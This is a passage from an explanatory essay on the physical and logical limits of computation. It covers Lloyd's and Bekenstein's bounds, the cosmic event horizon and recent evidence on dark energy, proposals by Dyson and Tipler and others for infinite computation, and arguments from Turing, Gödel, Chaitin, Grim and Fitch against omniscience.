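Lloyd calculated that radiation with that energy could store 2.1 × 10³¹ bits in a litre. Bekenstein's formula would allow about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits for the same mass and volume, so a correct bound can still be far above what any known kind of matter or radiation could achieve. Squeezing the kilogram into a black hole would leave its computing speed unchanged but reduce its memory to 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, and the hole would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

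Nobody knows how to build such a machine. Its memory would be a plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the power output of the Sun. A more realistic target is a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. Lloyd estimates that it could hold about 10²⁵ bits and perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

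Yudkowsky's series requires infinitely many ever-faster doublings, but these physical limits would stop it after a finite number. Hutter cites estimates that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Starting from the higher figure, a one-kilogram machine could double its speed about 80 times before reaching the limit for ordinary matter, and about 115 times before reaching the limit for pure energy. With ordinary exponential growth, doubling every two years, it would reach the pure-energy limit in about 230 years.

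### The universe as a computer

Lloyd later applied the same reasoning to the part of the universe whose light has had time to reach us. In *Computational capacity of the universe* (Lloyd, 2002), he concluded that it can have performed no more than about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang, on about 10⁹⁰ bits. If gravity can store information, the number of bits also rises to about 10¹²⁰. For comparison, he estimated that all the world's computers in 2001 had no more than 10²¹ bits of memory.

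The count of operations is an upper limit on how much computing the universe could have done so far. In Lloyd's model, it grows with the square of the universe's age because more matter comes into view as time passes, so it doesn't by itself limit future computing. The count works out to more than 10¹⁰² operations per second, so Kurzweil's figure of 10⁹⁰ calculations per second for an awakened universe is well below the rate that physics allows.

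### Growth at the speed of light

Once machines have reached the best possible design, they can gain computing power only by spreading. Nothing travels faster than light, so after *t* years they occupy at most a sphere with a radius of *t* light years. Its volume grows with the cube of *t*, and so does the matter in it, apart from local clumps and gaps.

Any exponential curve eventually overtakes any cubic one, because a cubic's percentage growth rate keeps falling. Here the rate after *t* years is 3/*t*, which is 3% a year after 100 years, 0.3% after 1,000 years and 0.003% after 100,000. Sandberg and Manheim calculate that steady growth of 2% a year would multiply the world economy by 10⁸⁶⁰ in 100,000 years. In that time, light from Earth would travel no farther than the Milky Way and its nearest neighbours.

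Bekenstein's formula multiplies energy by radius, so by that formula alone, maximum memory could grow with the fourth power of time rather than the cube. Any exponential growth would still eventually overtake it.

### The cosmic event horizon

Over billions of years, the expansion of space slows the spread further. In 1998 two teams of astronomers discovered that the expansion is speeding up, and physicists call the unknown cause dark energy.

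Suppose a light signal leaves Earth today, and we follow it on a map that shows every galaxy at its present distance. The signal always moves at the same speed, but the space ahead of it keeps stretching, so it covers less and less of the map each year. Once dark energy completely dominates, distances will double about every 12 billion years, and in each such period the signal will cover half as much of the map as in the one before. Like the series 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, its total progress is finite. The distance it can never pass is the cosmic event horizon:

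χ = *c* ∫ d*t*/*a*(*t*)

The integral runs from now into the infinite future, and *a*(*t*) is the size of the universe relative to today. Whether the integral is finite depends on *w*, the ratio of pressure to energy density for whatever dominates the universe. If *w* stays below −1/3, expansion keeps accelerating and the integral is finite, so there is a horizon. Dark energy whose density never changes has a *w* of exactly −1.

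Sandberg and Manheim put the horizon 14.5 billion light years away. The observable universe has a radius of about 46.5 billion light years, so only about 3% of its volume is still within reach, and that share is falling as more galaxies pass beyond the horizon. A ship that travelled faster than light could follow them, but according to relativity it could also carry messages into the past.

### How many doublings remain

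If the reachable matter is finite, Bekenstein's formula implies that it can store only a finite amount of information. Sandberg and Manheim calculate a maximum of 2.5 × 10¹⁰⁶ bits for the Milky Way and 8.3 × 10¹²¹ bits for the reachable universe. The first figure is actually in nats, and equals about 3.6 × 10¹⁰⁶ bits. Elsewhere they give 10¹³⁴ bits for the galaxy, by multiplying the maximum for one cubic centimetre by the galaxy's volume. That figure cannot be right, because maximum memory grows with surface area, not volume.

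The table starts from roughly 10²³ bits, a round figure for all the data stored in the world today.

| Memory | Bits | Doublings from today | Years, at one doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's one-kilogram computer | 2.1 × 10³¹ | 28 | 55 |
| The Milky Way's ordinary matter, turned into carbon with one bit per atom | 9.3 × 10⁶⁶ | 146 | 292 |
| The Milky Way at Bekenstein's limit | 2.5 × 10¹⁰⁶ | 277 | 554 |
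| The reachable universe at Bekenstein's limit | 8.3 × 10¹²¹ | 329 | 657 |

Growth at this pace could not last 657 years. After 554 years it would require the whole galaxy, but light that left Earth at the start would have travelled only 554 light years, and it would need at least 60,000 years to reach the galaxy's far side. The speed of light would end the doublings long before the event horizon became a limit.

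The conclusion hardly depends on the exact figures. If today's storage is a thousand times larger than assumed, each row has about ten fewer doublings. If physicists have underestimated the final limit by a factor of a googol, another 332 doublings become possible, and the same rate of growth would use them up in 664 years. Exponential growth could continue forever only if new physics removed the limits altogether.

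Even so, 8.3 × 10¹²¹ bits is almost 10⁹⁹ times what the world stores now. The limits rule out infinite computing power but allow any finite amount that futurists have forecast. Engineering problems may well stop progress much earlier, and Lloyd says there is no guarantee that anyone will ever reach the limits.

### Whether dark energy is weakening

The event horizon is the least certain of these limits, because it depends on how dark energy behaves for the rest of time. In 2021 Sandberg and Manheim wrote that there was no evidence either way on whether dark energy changes, but there is now some evidence that it does.

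The evidence that dark energy may be weakening comes mainly from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which is mapping almost 50 million galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe left a characteristic spacing between galaxies, which astronomers use as a ruler to measure how fast space expanded at different times. In March 2025, the DESI team published results from its first three years of observations. Combined with observations of exploding stars and the afterglow of the Big Bang, these results fit a weakening dark energy better than a constant one at 4.2 standard deviations, short of the five that physicists usually require before announcing a discovery.

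The evidence has since weakened. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026) reports that corrections to the data on exploding stars have cut the figure to between 3.2 and 3.4. Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *DESI DR2 Results IV*, added new measurements of distant gas clouds and found 3.2, or 2.7 without the exploding-star data. If dark energy is constant, chance would produce a 3.2 about once in 700 tries.

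Cosmologists disagree about what to make of this. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" by the result. George Efstathiou of the University of Cambridge is confident that the DESI team has misinterpreted its data. There are specific reasons for doubt:

- In DESI's first-year data, most of the preference for changing dark energy disappears if one leaves out 194 nearby exploding stars, as Gialamas (2026) reports in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*. The three-year data favour a change even without any exploding stars.
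- *Cosmological Concordance in an Especially Opaque Universe* (2026) finds no evidence of change in the DESI data and the afterglow if gas in the young universe scattered more of the afterglow's light than cosmologists usually assume.

Weaker dark energy would not by itself remove the horizon. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026), which combines DESI's results with six years of data from another survey, puts the present value of *w* at about −0.84, which is above −1 but still far below −1/3. The horizon disappears only if *w* rises past −1/3 and stays there. Measurements of the past cannot establish whether that will happen, so predicting it requires a theory of what dark energy is.

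In several theories that fit the data, cosmic acceleration eventually ends. *Thawing quintessence and transient cosmic acceleration in light of DESI* (de Souza, Rodrigues and Alcaniz, 2025) describes a temporary acceleration, driven by dark energy that stayed almost constant for most of cosmic history and has recently begun to change. *Relaxation Dark Energy* (Tasinato, 2026) describes dark energy that gradually loses its pressure and eventually thins out like ordinary matter. In this model, the acceleration stops in roughly 27 to 92 billion years and the integral for χ becomes infinite, so there is no event horizon.

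In other theories, the universe eventually collapses. Gialamas fits a model to data in which a field's energy can become negative, which would eventually make the universe contract. Given the data and starting assumptions, the probability of contraction is 93.8%, although the universe does not contract in the single best-fitting version of the model. The figure applies only if such a field exists, and the fit gives no date for the contraction. A collapse would normally end all computing, though Tipler's theory of infinite computation requires one.

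If the horizon did disappear, the amount of reachable matter could grow without limit. In a universe like Tasinato's, the distance a signal covers, measured between objects' present-day positions, eventually grows with the cube root of time, so the amount of matter within reach grows in proportion to time. This would be useful only if matter lasted, and Sandberg and Manheim note that many theories predict that protons eventually decay, which would destroy all ordinary matter.

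If the universe's expansion stopped accelerating, erasing a bit could also take less energy. Accelerating expansion creates an event horizon, which gives off faint radiation that keeps the universe from cooling below a fixed temperature. Without the horizon, the universe could keep cooling forever, and the energy needed to erase a bit could fall towards zero. The physicist Freeman Dyson's plan for endless computation on a finite supply of energy requires this.

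## Proposals for infinite computation

Finite energy does not by itself rule out an infinite number of computing steps. Freeman Dyson proposed a form of life that runs forever by using less energy for each thought than for the last. Frank Tipler proposed one that thinks ever faster as the universe collapses. Others have looked for places where gravity would let a computer run forever while its user waits only a few hours.

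### Dyson's ever-slower life

Dyson (1979), in *Time Without End*, asked whether life could last forever in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. He assumed that consciousness depends on a brain's structure rather than its material, so minds could move from flesh into something that works in extreme cold, such as a computer or a cloud of dust. He also assumed that if a copy of a living creature has half the original's energy at every level, and its surroundings are at half the temperature, the copy has the same experiences at half the speed. The equations of quantum mechanics make this scaling rule plausible, but Dyson conceded that no experiment could yet test it.

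Under this rule, the energy cost of a thought falls in proportion to the temperature. Dyson worked with integrals, but a geometric series shows the idea. Suppose a civilisation spends half its energy on a million thoughts and then waits until the temperature has halved. The next million thoughts cost half as much, the million after that a quarter as much, and so on:

energy used: ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1

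thoughts, in millions: 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

The civilisation never quite exhausts its original store of energy, and it never has to stop thinking.

The creature must also get rid of its waste heat. A colder creature uses less energy per thought and has fewer thoughts per second, so its power use falls with the square of the temperature. But the most heat a given amount of matter can radiate falls with the cube, so below a certain temperature the creature would produce heat faster than it could radiate it. Dyson's solution was for life to hibernate for a growing share of the time and keep radiating heat while it slept.

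In his worked example, the temperature and the share of time spent awake both fall in proportion to *t*^(−3/8), where *t* is the age of the universe. The number of thoughts per year then falls as *t*^(−3/4), and the energy used per year as *t*^(−9/8). A quantity that falls as *t*^(−*p*) has a finite total over infinite time only if *p* is greater than 1, so the total energy used is finite and the number of thoughts is infinite.

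Dyson calculated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live forever on about 6 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun gives off in a few hours. But its thoughts would come more and more slowly. Their total number would grow with the fourth root of the universe's age, so having ten times as many would take 10,000 times as long. The total is only a potential infinity, meaning that it would grow without limit but be finite at any given time.

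Memory is a harder problem. Dyson called immortality with a finite memory "highly unsatisfactory", because the immortals would eventually have to erase all trace of their origins to make room for new experience. A fixed number of atoms can hold only a limited number of digital records, so he suggested storing information in quantities that vary continuously, such as the angle between two stars. As the stars moved apart, astronomers could measure the angle to more and more digits. The capacity of such a memory would grow only with the logarithm of time, so each tenfold increase in the universe's age would add the same small amount. Thoughts would accumulate much faster, so the society would have to forget an ever larger share of them.

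The plan also needs matter that lasts. Dyson assumed that protons never decay, although several theories published before his paper predicted that they do.

### The lowest possible temperature

In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), Krauss and Starkman argued that Dyson's plan fails if dark energy is constant, because the event horizon's radiation then sets a minimum temperature, and nothing can stay colder than that without using energy. For the dark energy they assumed, the minimum is about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. Once life has cooled that far, the energy needed for each thought stops falling, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts. The radiation can't serve as fuel, because cooling a body enough to absorb it takes more energy than the radiation provides.

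The finite number could still be enormous. Under Dyson's scaling rule, the energy a human body uses in one second would sustain more than 10³² seconds of experience at that temperature. Each second of experience would take more than 10²⁴ years to pass.

Krauss and Starkman also raised objections that would apply without dark energy:

- A civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy, even in an infinite universe, because expansion thins matter out faster than machines can gather it.
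- A hibernating creature needs an alarm clock. The clock uses energy, and any clock made of finite matter eventually breaks, with nobody awake to mend it.
- A finite system of fixed size has a gap between its lowest energy level and the next one up. When the temperature falls far below that gap, the system can no longer take in or give off energy, and it stops.
- Reversible computing avoids the cost of erasing bits, but a mind with finite memory has to erase something before it can store anything new. Without erasing, it could only reshuffle the same data.

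Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, accepted the energy-gap argument for digital life, which stores information in separate states such as 0 and 1, but rejected it for analog life, which uses continuous quantities. His example was an intelligent cloud of dust grains from Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*. The cloud can expand as it cools, which gives each grain more and more possible states, so no fixed energy gap freezes it.

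Dyson conceded the point for digital computers, so this reply offers little help to anyone who expects infinite thought from them. It also does not remove the lowest temperature. In an interview that Farber (2018) shared as *Time to Speak About the Gods??*, Dyson said of his old proposal that "that whole discussion, in fact, is now wrong", because the universe's expansion is accelerating. He thought physicists did not yet know enough about the acceleration to work out what should replace the proposal.

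Some of Dyson's plan can still work if dark energy is not constant. Freese and Kinney found in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* (2002) that the event horizon doesn't have to disappear. If *w* stays at any fixed value above −1, the horizon keeps growing and its temperature falls as 1/*t*, faster than the plan requires. The recent estimate of −0.84 would be high enough if it were correct and *w* never changed, but the evidence against a value of exactly −1 is still weak.

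Memory would remain finite even then, because accelerating expansion carries new building material out of reach. Freese and Kinney conclude that life might be immortal but that every individual is mortal. With a finite memory, an infinite series of thoughts would contain only finitely many different ones. This rules out infinite knowledge but not obviously infinite pleasure, since a pleasure might count each time it recurs.

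### Tipler's Omega Point

Dyson's paper led Tipler to ask whether life could also last forever in a universe that collapses. He and the cosmologist John Barrow discussed the idea in their 1986 book *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*. The book ends with a prediction, far beyond anything Kurzweil forecasts, that life will finally have stored an infinite amount of information, "including all bits of knowledge which it is logically possible to know".

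Tipler (1994), in *The Physics of Immortality*, set three conditions for life to last forever. Information processing must continue until the end of time, the total amount processed must be infinite, and the amount stored must grow without limit. He required unlimited storage because a machine with finite memory would eventually repeat itself, and he did not count endless repetition as living forever.

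A collapsing universe gets hotter, so storing each bit takes more energy. But the collapse can also supply energy. If the universe shrinks faster in one direction than in the others, radiation travelling in that direction becomes hotter than the rest, and an engine can run on the temperature difference. Under the right conditions, the available energy grows without limit as the universe approaches zero size. Life could then think faster and faster, and fit infinitely many thoughts into the finite time left.

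Dyson had reached the opposite conclusion about a collapsing universe, but he assumed that it would shrink equally in all directions. Its temperature then rises as *τ*^(−2/3), where *τ* is the time left. If the speed of thought is proportional to the temperature, only finitely many thoughts can occur before the end. But if one dimension shrinks in proportion to *τ*, radiation along it heats up as 1/*τ*, and the number of possible thoughts becomes infinite.

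A universe left to itself would be very unlikely to collapse in this way. It would flatten in one direction for a while, become rounder, and then flatten in another. In Tipler's theory, life must therefore spread through the whole universe beforehand and steer the collapse. It must also prevent event horizons from forming, so that all its parts can stay in contact. If it succeeds, every path that lasts until the end of time leads to a single final point, the Omega Point.

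Tipler's definitions place that point on the boundary of spacetime, so it is not a moment in time. The number 1 similarly bounds the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 without belonging to it. At every moment before the end, life has stored a finite amount of information. So even if the whole theory were true, no one would ever know infinitely many things.

The physicist David Deutsch used part of Tipler's Omega Point theory in his 1997 book *The Fabric of Reality*. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) quotes his summary, in which the universe is finite in space and time but its memory, computing steps and energy "are all unlimited". Deutsch believed that the laws of physics must allow a computer that can simulate any possible physical environment, and such a computer needs unlimited memory and time. He did not accept Tipler's claim that the Omega Point is God.

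Critics objected that Tipler had assumed what he needed to prove. His theory includes a boundary condition, a requirement on the end state of the universe, which guarantees that life will survive until then. Fourmilab's *Tipler's Physics of Immortality* argues that the same method could guarantee the return of Jesus on Easter Day 2001. It also objects that Tipler never explains how to build a computer from free quarks and pure energy.

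### Tipler's answer to accelerating expansion

Tipler's first testable prediction was that the universe is closed, which in the models he used meant that it would eventually collapse. Four years later, astronomers found that its expansion was speeding up. In an interview with Horgan (2024), in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, Tipler said that he should have predicted this. He had expected the acceleration to happen while the universe was contracting, and he called that "the worst mistake of my life". He now argues that the laws of physics require a collapse anyway:

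1. If the universe expanded forever, every black hole would eventually evaporate completely.
2. Complete evaporation would break unitarity, the rule in quantum mechanics that physical processes never destroy information.
3. The universe must therefore end before any black hole has finished evaporating, and in general relativity it can end only in a final singularity.
4. If there were event horizons at that singularity, Bekenstein's bound would force the universe's entropy down to zero, but the second law of thermodynamics says that entropy cannot fall. There must therefore be no horizons, and intelligent life must be present to remove them.

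The second step is the weakest, because many physicists expect the radiation from an evaporating black hole to carry its information away, which would preserve unitarity without ending the universe. The fourth step is also odd, because if a law of physics requires horizons to vanish, they would normally do so without anyone's help.

Contraction is likely under the model that Gialamas fitted to recent data, but Tipler's proposal also requires a civilisation that controls the whole universe. Tipler told Horgan that almost all of the computing would take place when the universe was smaller than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Physicists have no tested theory of gravity at that scale, so nobody knows whether computing would be possible there.

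### Zeno machines

A Zeno machine would finish infinitely many steps without waiting for the universe to cool or collapse. Its first step would take half a second and each later step half as long as the one before, so it would finish them all in one second. It is named after the Greek philosopher Zeno of Elea, who argued that a runner can never finish a race because he must first cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on. Yudkowsky's series of ever-faster doublings has the same form.

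The idea raises a logical puzzle. In 1954 the philosopher James Thomson imagined a lamp that someone switches on and off at these shrinking intervals. When the time is up, the lamp must be either on or off, but the sequence has no last step, so it does not determine which. This is not a contradiction, and some tasks avoid the problem. For example, a machine that searches for a number with a given property and leaves a permanent mark if it finds one would have a definite result.

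Physics is the greater obstacle. By Margolus and Levitin's theorem, a step that takes half as long needs at least twice as much energy. The machine must also keep shrinking, because a signal can cross only half the distance in half the time. The machine would become a black hole by about the 143rd step, because so much energy would be packed into so little space.

### Endless time near a black hole

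General relativity seems to offer a way to avoid this, because time can pass at very different rates for different travellers. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, a computer can run forever at an ordinary speed while its entire history lies in the past of a single event, which another traveller can reach in a finite time by their own watch. Philosophers call these solutions Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, after David Malament and Mark Hogarth.

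Suppose the computer tests whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers, and sends a signal only if it finds an exception. If the traveller reaches the event without receiving a signal, there are no exceptions. The computer has checked infinitely many cases without ever running fast. The standard equations for a rotating black hole allow something like this. The computer stays outside while the traveller falls in and crosses an inner horizon, from which the whole infinite future of the outside world is visible in a finite time.

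In their 1993 paper *Forever Is a Day*, the philosophers John Earman and John Norton found serious physical problems with such schemes. The traveller receives an infinite time's worth of signals in a finite time, so the signals arrive at ever higher frequencies and energies. Even faint stray light from outside would become intense enough to destroy the traveller. The traveller could also mistake something from a singularity for a message from the computer, because conditions in the rest of the universe do not fully determine what happens at the crucial event.

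The computer would have to survive forever, and it would need more and more memory to test larger numbers, so the limits on matter and energy would apply again. The black hole would have to last forever too, but according to Stephen Hawking's theory, black holes evaporate.

### What the universe would have to be like

| Proposal | What would have to be true | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dyson's hibernating life | The universe cools towards absolute zero, matter lasts forever, and memory can keep growing | Constant dark energy would prevent the cooling, and it is uncertain whether dark energy is constant |
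| Tipler's Omega Point | The universe collapses unevenly under the control of life, and computing works below the Planck length | Expansion is accelerating, and no tested theory covers such small scales |
| A Zeno machine | Steps can become ever faster without the machine turning into a black hole | Quantum mechanics and general relativity together imply the opposite |
| A Malament–Hogarth computer | Suitable regions exist and are survivable, and the computer and its memory last forever | The regions are known only from equations |

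Even if one of these proposals worked, infinite computation would not bring omniscience, because a computer could not recover an event that left no trace, however long it ran. Dyson hoped that his immortals would never know everything and that the physical world would turn out to be inexhaustible, with "new information coming in" however far into the future they lived. He took the idea from Kurt Gödel's proof that no finite set of axioms can answer every question in mathematics.

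## What logic prevents any mind from knowing

Whether knowledge could grow forever is a separate question from whether any mind could be omniscient. Dyson hoped that knowledge could grow forever but that omniscience was impossible. Logicians and philosophers have produced several arguments against omniscience, some of which would apply even to a computer with unlimited time and energy. Most of these arguments don't count against endless growth, and a few support it because they imply that there will always be more to discover.

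### The diagonal argument

Most of these arguments use a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century. It starts with a supposedly complete list of all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. It then builds a new sequence by taking the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second, and so on down the diagonal, and changing each 0 to 1 and each 1 to 0. If the list begins with 010…, 110… and 001…, the diagonal begins 011 and the new sequence begins 100.

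The new sequence differs from the first one on the list in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on, so it is missing from the list. Plus Magazine calls this procedure "diagonalising", and notes that anyone with a rule for producing the list also has a rule for producing the missing sequence. Adding that sequence to the list does not complete it, because the same procedure then produces another missing sequence.

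### Programs that may never stop

The mathematician David Hilbert asked for a mechanical method of deciding whether any given formula of logic is provable. *On Computable Numbers* (Turing, 1936) showed that no such method exists. A lecture from the University of Oxford (2018) presents a very similar argument about the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program ever stops.

Some programs, such as a search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, stop only if a mathematical claim is false. A general method for predicting whether programs stop would settle all such claims. The proof that there is no such method takes three steps:

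1. Suppose that a program H can take any program and any input, and always report correctly whether that program stops on that input.
2. Use H to build another program, D. Given the text of a program, D runs H to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text. If the result is yes, D loops forever. If the result is no, D stops.
3. Give D its own text. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs forever. If H predicts that D will run forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

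The proof assumes that H is a program and that it has to be right about every program. It allows a method that is right about many programs and gives no answer for the rest. It also allows a more powerful kind of machine, such as a Malament–Hogarth computer, which could settle whether any ordinary program stops. But the same proof applies to programs written for Malament–Hogarth computers, so no computer of that kind could predict whether every such program stops.

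Unlike Turing's imaginary machines, real computers have limited memory. A computer with *n* bits and no new input must stop or start repeating itself within 2ⁿ steps, so a somewhat larger computer could predict its behaviour by running a copy and counting the steps. But for 400 bits, the count could reach 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, more than Lloyd's limit on all the operations the universe has performed so far. Some questions that logic allows a mind to answer would still take too long to answer by brute force.

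### Truths that a set of axioms cannot prove

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is about formal systems. A formal system consists of axioms and rules, and a machine can check whether any supposed proof follows them. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete if it always proves one or the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic is incomplete. The main steps of the proof are:

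1. Give every formula and every proof a code number, so that statements about proofs become statements about numbers.
2. Write a formula of arithmetic that is true of a number exactly when the formula with that code number has a proof in the system.
3. Use a version of the diagonal argument to construct a sentence, G, that is true if and only if the system does not prove G.
4. Suppose the system proved G. It could then also prove that G has a proof, which amounts to proving that G is false. The system would be inconsistent.

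A consistent system therefore does not prove G, which means G is true. If the system proves only true statements, it cannot prove the negation of G either. Gödel's second theorem adds that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

The theorem concerns only what a particular system can prove, so it does not imply that some truths are beyond all proof. Anyone who trusts the system can add G as a new axiom, and then G has a one-line proof. Mathematicians also move to stronger systems for other reasons. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein went beyond the standard axioms of arithmetic to prove that certain sequences of whole numbers always end at zero. It was not known that he had to until 1982, when Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that those axioms are too weak to prove the result.

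Adding axioms never completes the system, because the enlarged system has a new unprovable sentence. If a fixed program chooses all the new axioms, the program and everything it will ever add form a single formal system, and Gödel's theorem applies to that system too. It may also be unclear which axiom to add. The usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the hypothesis may have no truth value.

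The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human minds surpass every machine, because a person can see that G is true although the machine cannot prove it. But G is true only if the system is consistent, and people cannot always tell whether a complicated system is consistent. Gödel's theorem alone therefore does not show that human minds surpass machines, as *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem* also concludes.

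The limits affect some parts of mathematics more than others. Alfred Tarski showed that a mechanical method can settle every question in elementary Euclidean geometry. However, no general method can determine whether an equation built from whole numbers, addition and multiplication has whole-number solutions. A mind can still keep solving particular equations and learning more mathematics forever, though incompleteness prevents it from ever finishing.

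### The digits of Omega

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin found a number, Omega, whose digits supply infinitely many unprovable truths like G. Omega is the probability that a random program eventually stops, when each bit is chosen by a coin toss and the programming language allows no complete program to be the beginning of a longer one.

In *The Halting Probability Omega*, Chaitin explains that each *K*-bit program that stops adds 1/2ᴷ to Omega. If only the programs 10 and 110 stopped, Omega would be 1/4 + 1/8, or 0.011 in binary. In a full programming language, infinitely many programs stop.

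Someone who knows exactly how many of a thousand programs eventually stop, a number that fits in ten bits, can work out which ones do. They can run all thousand side by side until that many have stopped, and the others never will. The first *N* binary digits of Omega can be used similarly. One can run every program and add up the contributions of those that stop, until the total reaches the value of those digits. Any program of *N* bits or fewer that is still running will never stop, because its contribution would make Omega larger than its digits allow.

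A short program therefore cannot produce many digits of Omega, because its output could be used to solve the halting problem for programs much longer than itself. In the language Chaitin uses in *The Limits of Mathematics*, any program that produces the first *N* digits must be more than *N* − 8,000 bits long.

The same limit applies to axioms, because a program could search everything they prove for statements about Omega. Chaitin measures a theory by the length of the shortest program that generates all its theorems. In *From Philosophy to Program Size*, he states that a theory of *N* bits can determine at most *N* + *c* digits of Omega, where *c* is a constant. The result assumes that the theory proves nothing false about the digits. *From Heisenberg to Goedel via Chaitin* describes Robert Solovay's version of Omega, for which the usual axioms of set theory cannot determine even one digit.

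New axioms help less with Omega's digits than they do with Gödel's theorem. According to Chaitin, essentially the only way to obtain more digits is to add the digits themselves as axioms, so each new digit requires about one more bit of axioms. Guesses at Omega are also hard to check. The running total will eventually exceed a guess that is too low, but no amount of computing will show that a guess is too high.

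Omega therefore means that no mind, however clever, could derive all of mathematics from a few principles. In *Leibniz, Information, Math and Physics*, Chaitin presents Omega as a refutation of Hilbert's belief that one fixed theory could cover all of mathematics. Some mathematical truths cannot be derived from simpler ones, so a mind needs correspondingly more memory to know more of them.

### Whether there is a totality of truths

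Turing, Gödel and Chaitin proved limits on programs and formal systems. The philosopher Patrick Grim has an argument that would apply to any mind, including God's. Plantinga and Grim (1993) debate it in letters in *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments*.

Grim relies on Cantor's theorem that every set has more subsets than members. A set of three objects, for example, has eight subsets, counting the empty one and the full one. If someone pairs each member of an infinite set with a different subset, the pairing always leaves out the subset made up of every member that is not in its own paired subset. No member can be paired with this subset, because that member would belong to it if and only if it did not.

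Suppose a set T contains every truth. For each subset of T there is a further truth about that subset, such as that a particular truth does or does not belong to it. There are therefore at least as many truths as subsets of T. But T has more subsets than members, so some truths must be missing from T. An omniscient being's knowledge would form a set of all truths, so Grim concludes that no being can be omniscient.

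Alvin Plantinga, a philosopher of religion, accepts that there may be no set of all truths but denies that omniscience requires one. The statement "Every proposition is either true or not true" seems to be about all propositions, and it makes sense even if no set contains them all. Likewise, a being could know every truth even if those truths formed no set.

Grim responds with a version of the argument that uses properties instead of sets. It implies that no property belongs to all truths and only to truths, and that no proposition is really about all propositions. Plantinga raises two objections:

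- The argument needs a complicated "diagonal" property, similar to Cantor's collection of unpaired members. Plantinga finds it more plausible that no such property exists than that nobody can speak about all propositions. Grim replies that the property looks perfectly ordinary, and that Plantinga has no principle for deciding which diagonal properties to reject.
- Grim's conclusion undermines itself. "No proposition is about all propositions" is a proposition about all propositions. Grim suggests putting the troublesome phrases in quotation marks, but Plantinga asks what the conclusion would be without them.

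Grim and Plantinga both describe the result as a clash of intuitions. Lembke (2012), in *Grim, Omniscience, and Cantor's Theorem*, sides largely with Plantinga. Catterson (2023), in *Truth without truths*, argues that truths do not form a countable totality, so the lack of a set of all truths does not show that anything is missing from a complete description of the world. The second step of Grim's argument is also open to doubt. Some philosophers count all necessary truths as a single proposition, and on that view the facts about which truths belong to which subsets do not supply a new truth for each subset.

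Plantinga's original reply seems strong enough to defend omniscience against the charge of self-contradiction, but it doesn't show that a physical mind could be omniscient. If Grim is right instead, any definite collection of truths leaves some out. No being could then know every truth, which would support the hope that discovery will never end.

### Truths that nobody could know

A short proof also threatens the more modest hope that every truth is knowable, even if no single mind ever knows them all. The logician Frederic Fitch published the proof in 1963. He had received it in 1945 from an anonymous referee, whom researchers identified sixty years later as Alonzo Church.

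Suppose a beach had an even number of pebbles at noon yesterday, and nobody ever finds this out. Then the sentence "The number of pebbles was even, and nobody ever knows that it was" is true. To know that this sentence is true, someone would have to know both halves. But if they knew the first half, the second half would be false, and nobody can know something false. The sentence is therefore true but impossible to know.

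The same reasoning works for any truth that nobody ever knows, so if even one such truth exists, at least one truth is unknowable. It follows that if every truth can be known, every truth is known by someone at some time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002) lists the proof's few assumptions: anyone who knows "A and B" knows A and knows B, only truths can be known, and some standard rules about possibility and necessity hold.

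One reply is to restrict which truths count as knowable:

- Neil Tennant requires only that a truth be knowable if knowing it would not lead to a contradiction. The sentence about the pebbles fails this test, so his principle does not cover it.
- Michael Dummett limits the principle to basic statements and builds up more complex truths from them. This also excludes the pebble sentence, but it excludes many complex statements that people can obviously know.
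- Dorothy Edgington suggests that someone in a different possible situation could know that, in the actual one, the number is even and nobody knows it. Timothy Williamson objects that a person who does not actually exist would have no way of singling out the actual world in thought.

Critics complain that Tennant has no reason for his restriction except to avoid the paradox. Tennant answers that the restriction leaves the important dispute open, because philosophers who believe in unknowable truths usually have something more substantial in mind than a logical trick.

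Tennant's restriction hardly limits the growth of knowledge. The unknowable sentence is about people's ignorance, and the proof doesn't stop anyone from counting the pebbles. If someone does, the sentence becomes false, so it is no longer an unknown truth. The proof does not rule out omniscience either, since it starts from a truth that nobody ever knows, and a world with an omniscient mind would contain no such truth.

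### Minds inside the universe they predict

The French scholar Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of every object, and so could calculate the entire future. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proves that no such intellect could exist inside the universe it predicts. He uses the term "inference device" for anything someone can set up to answer yes-or-no questions about the universe, whether by observing, predicting or remembering.

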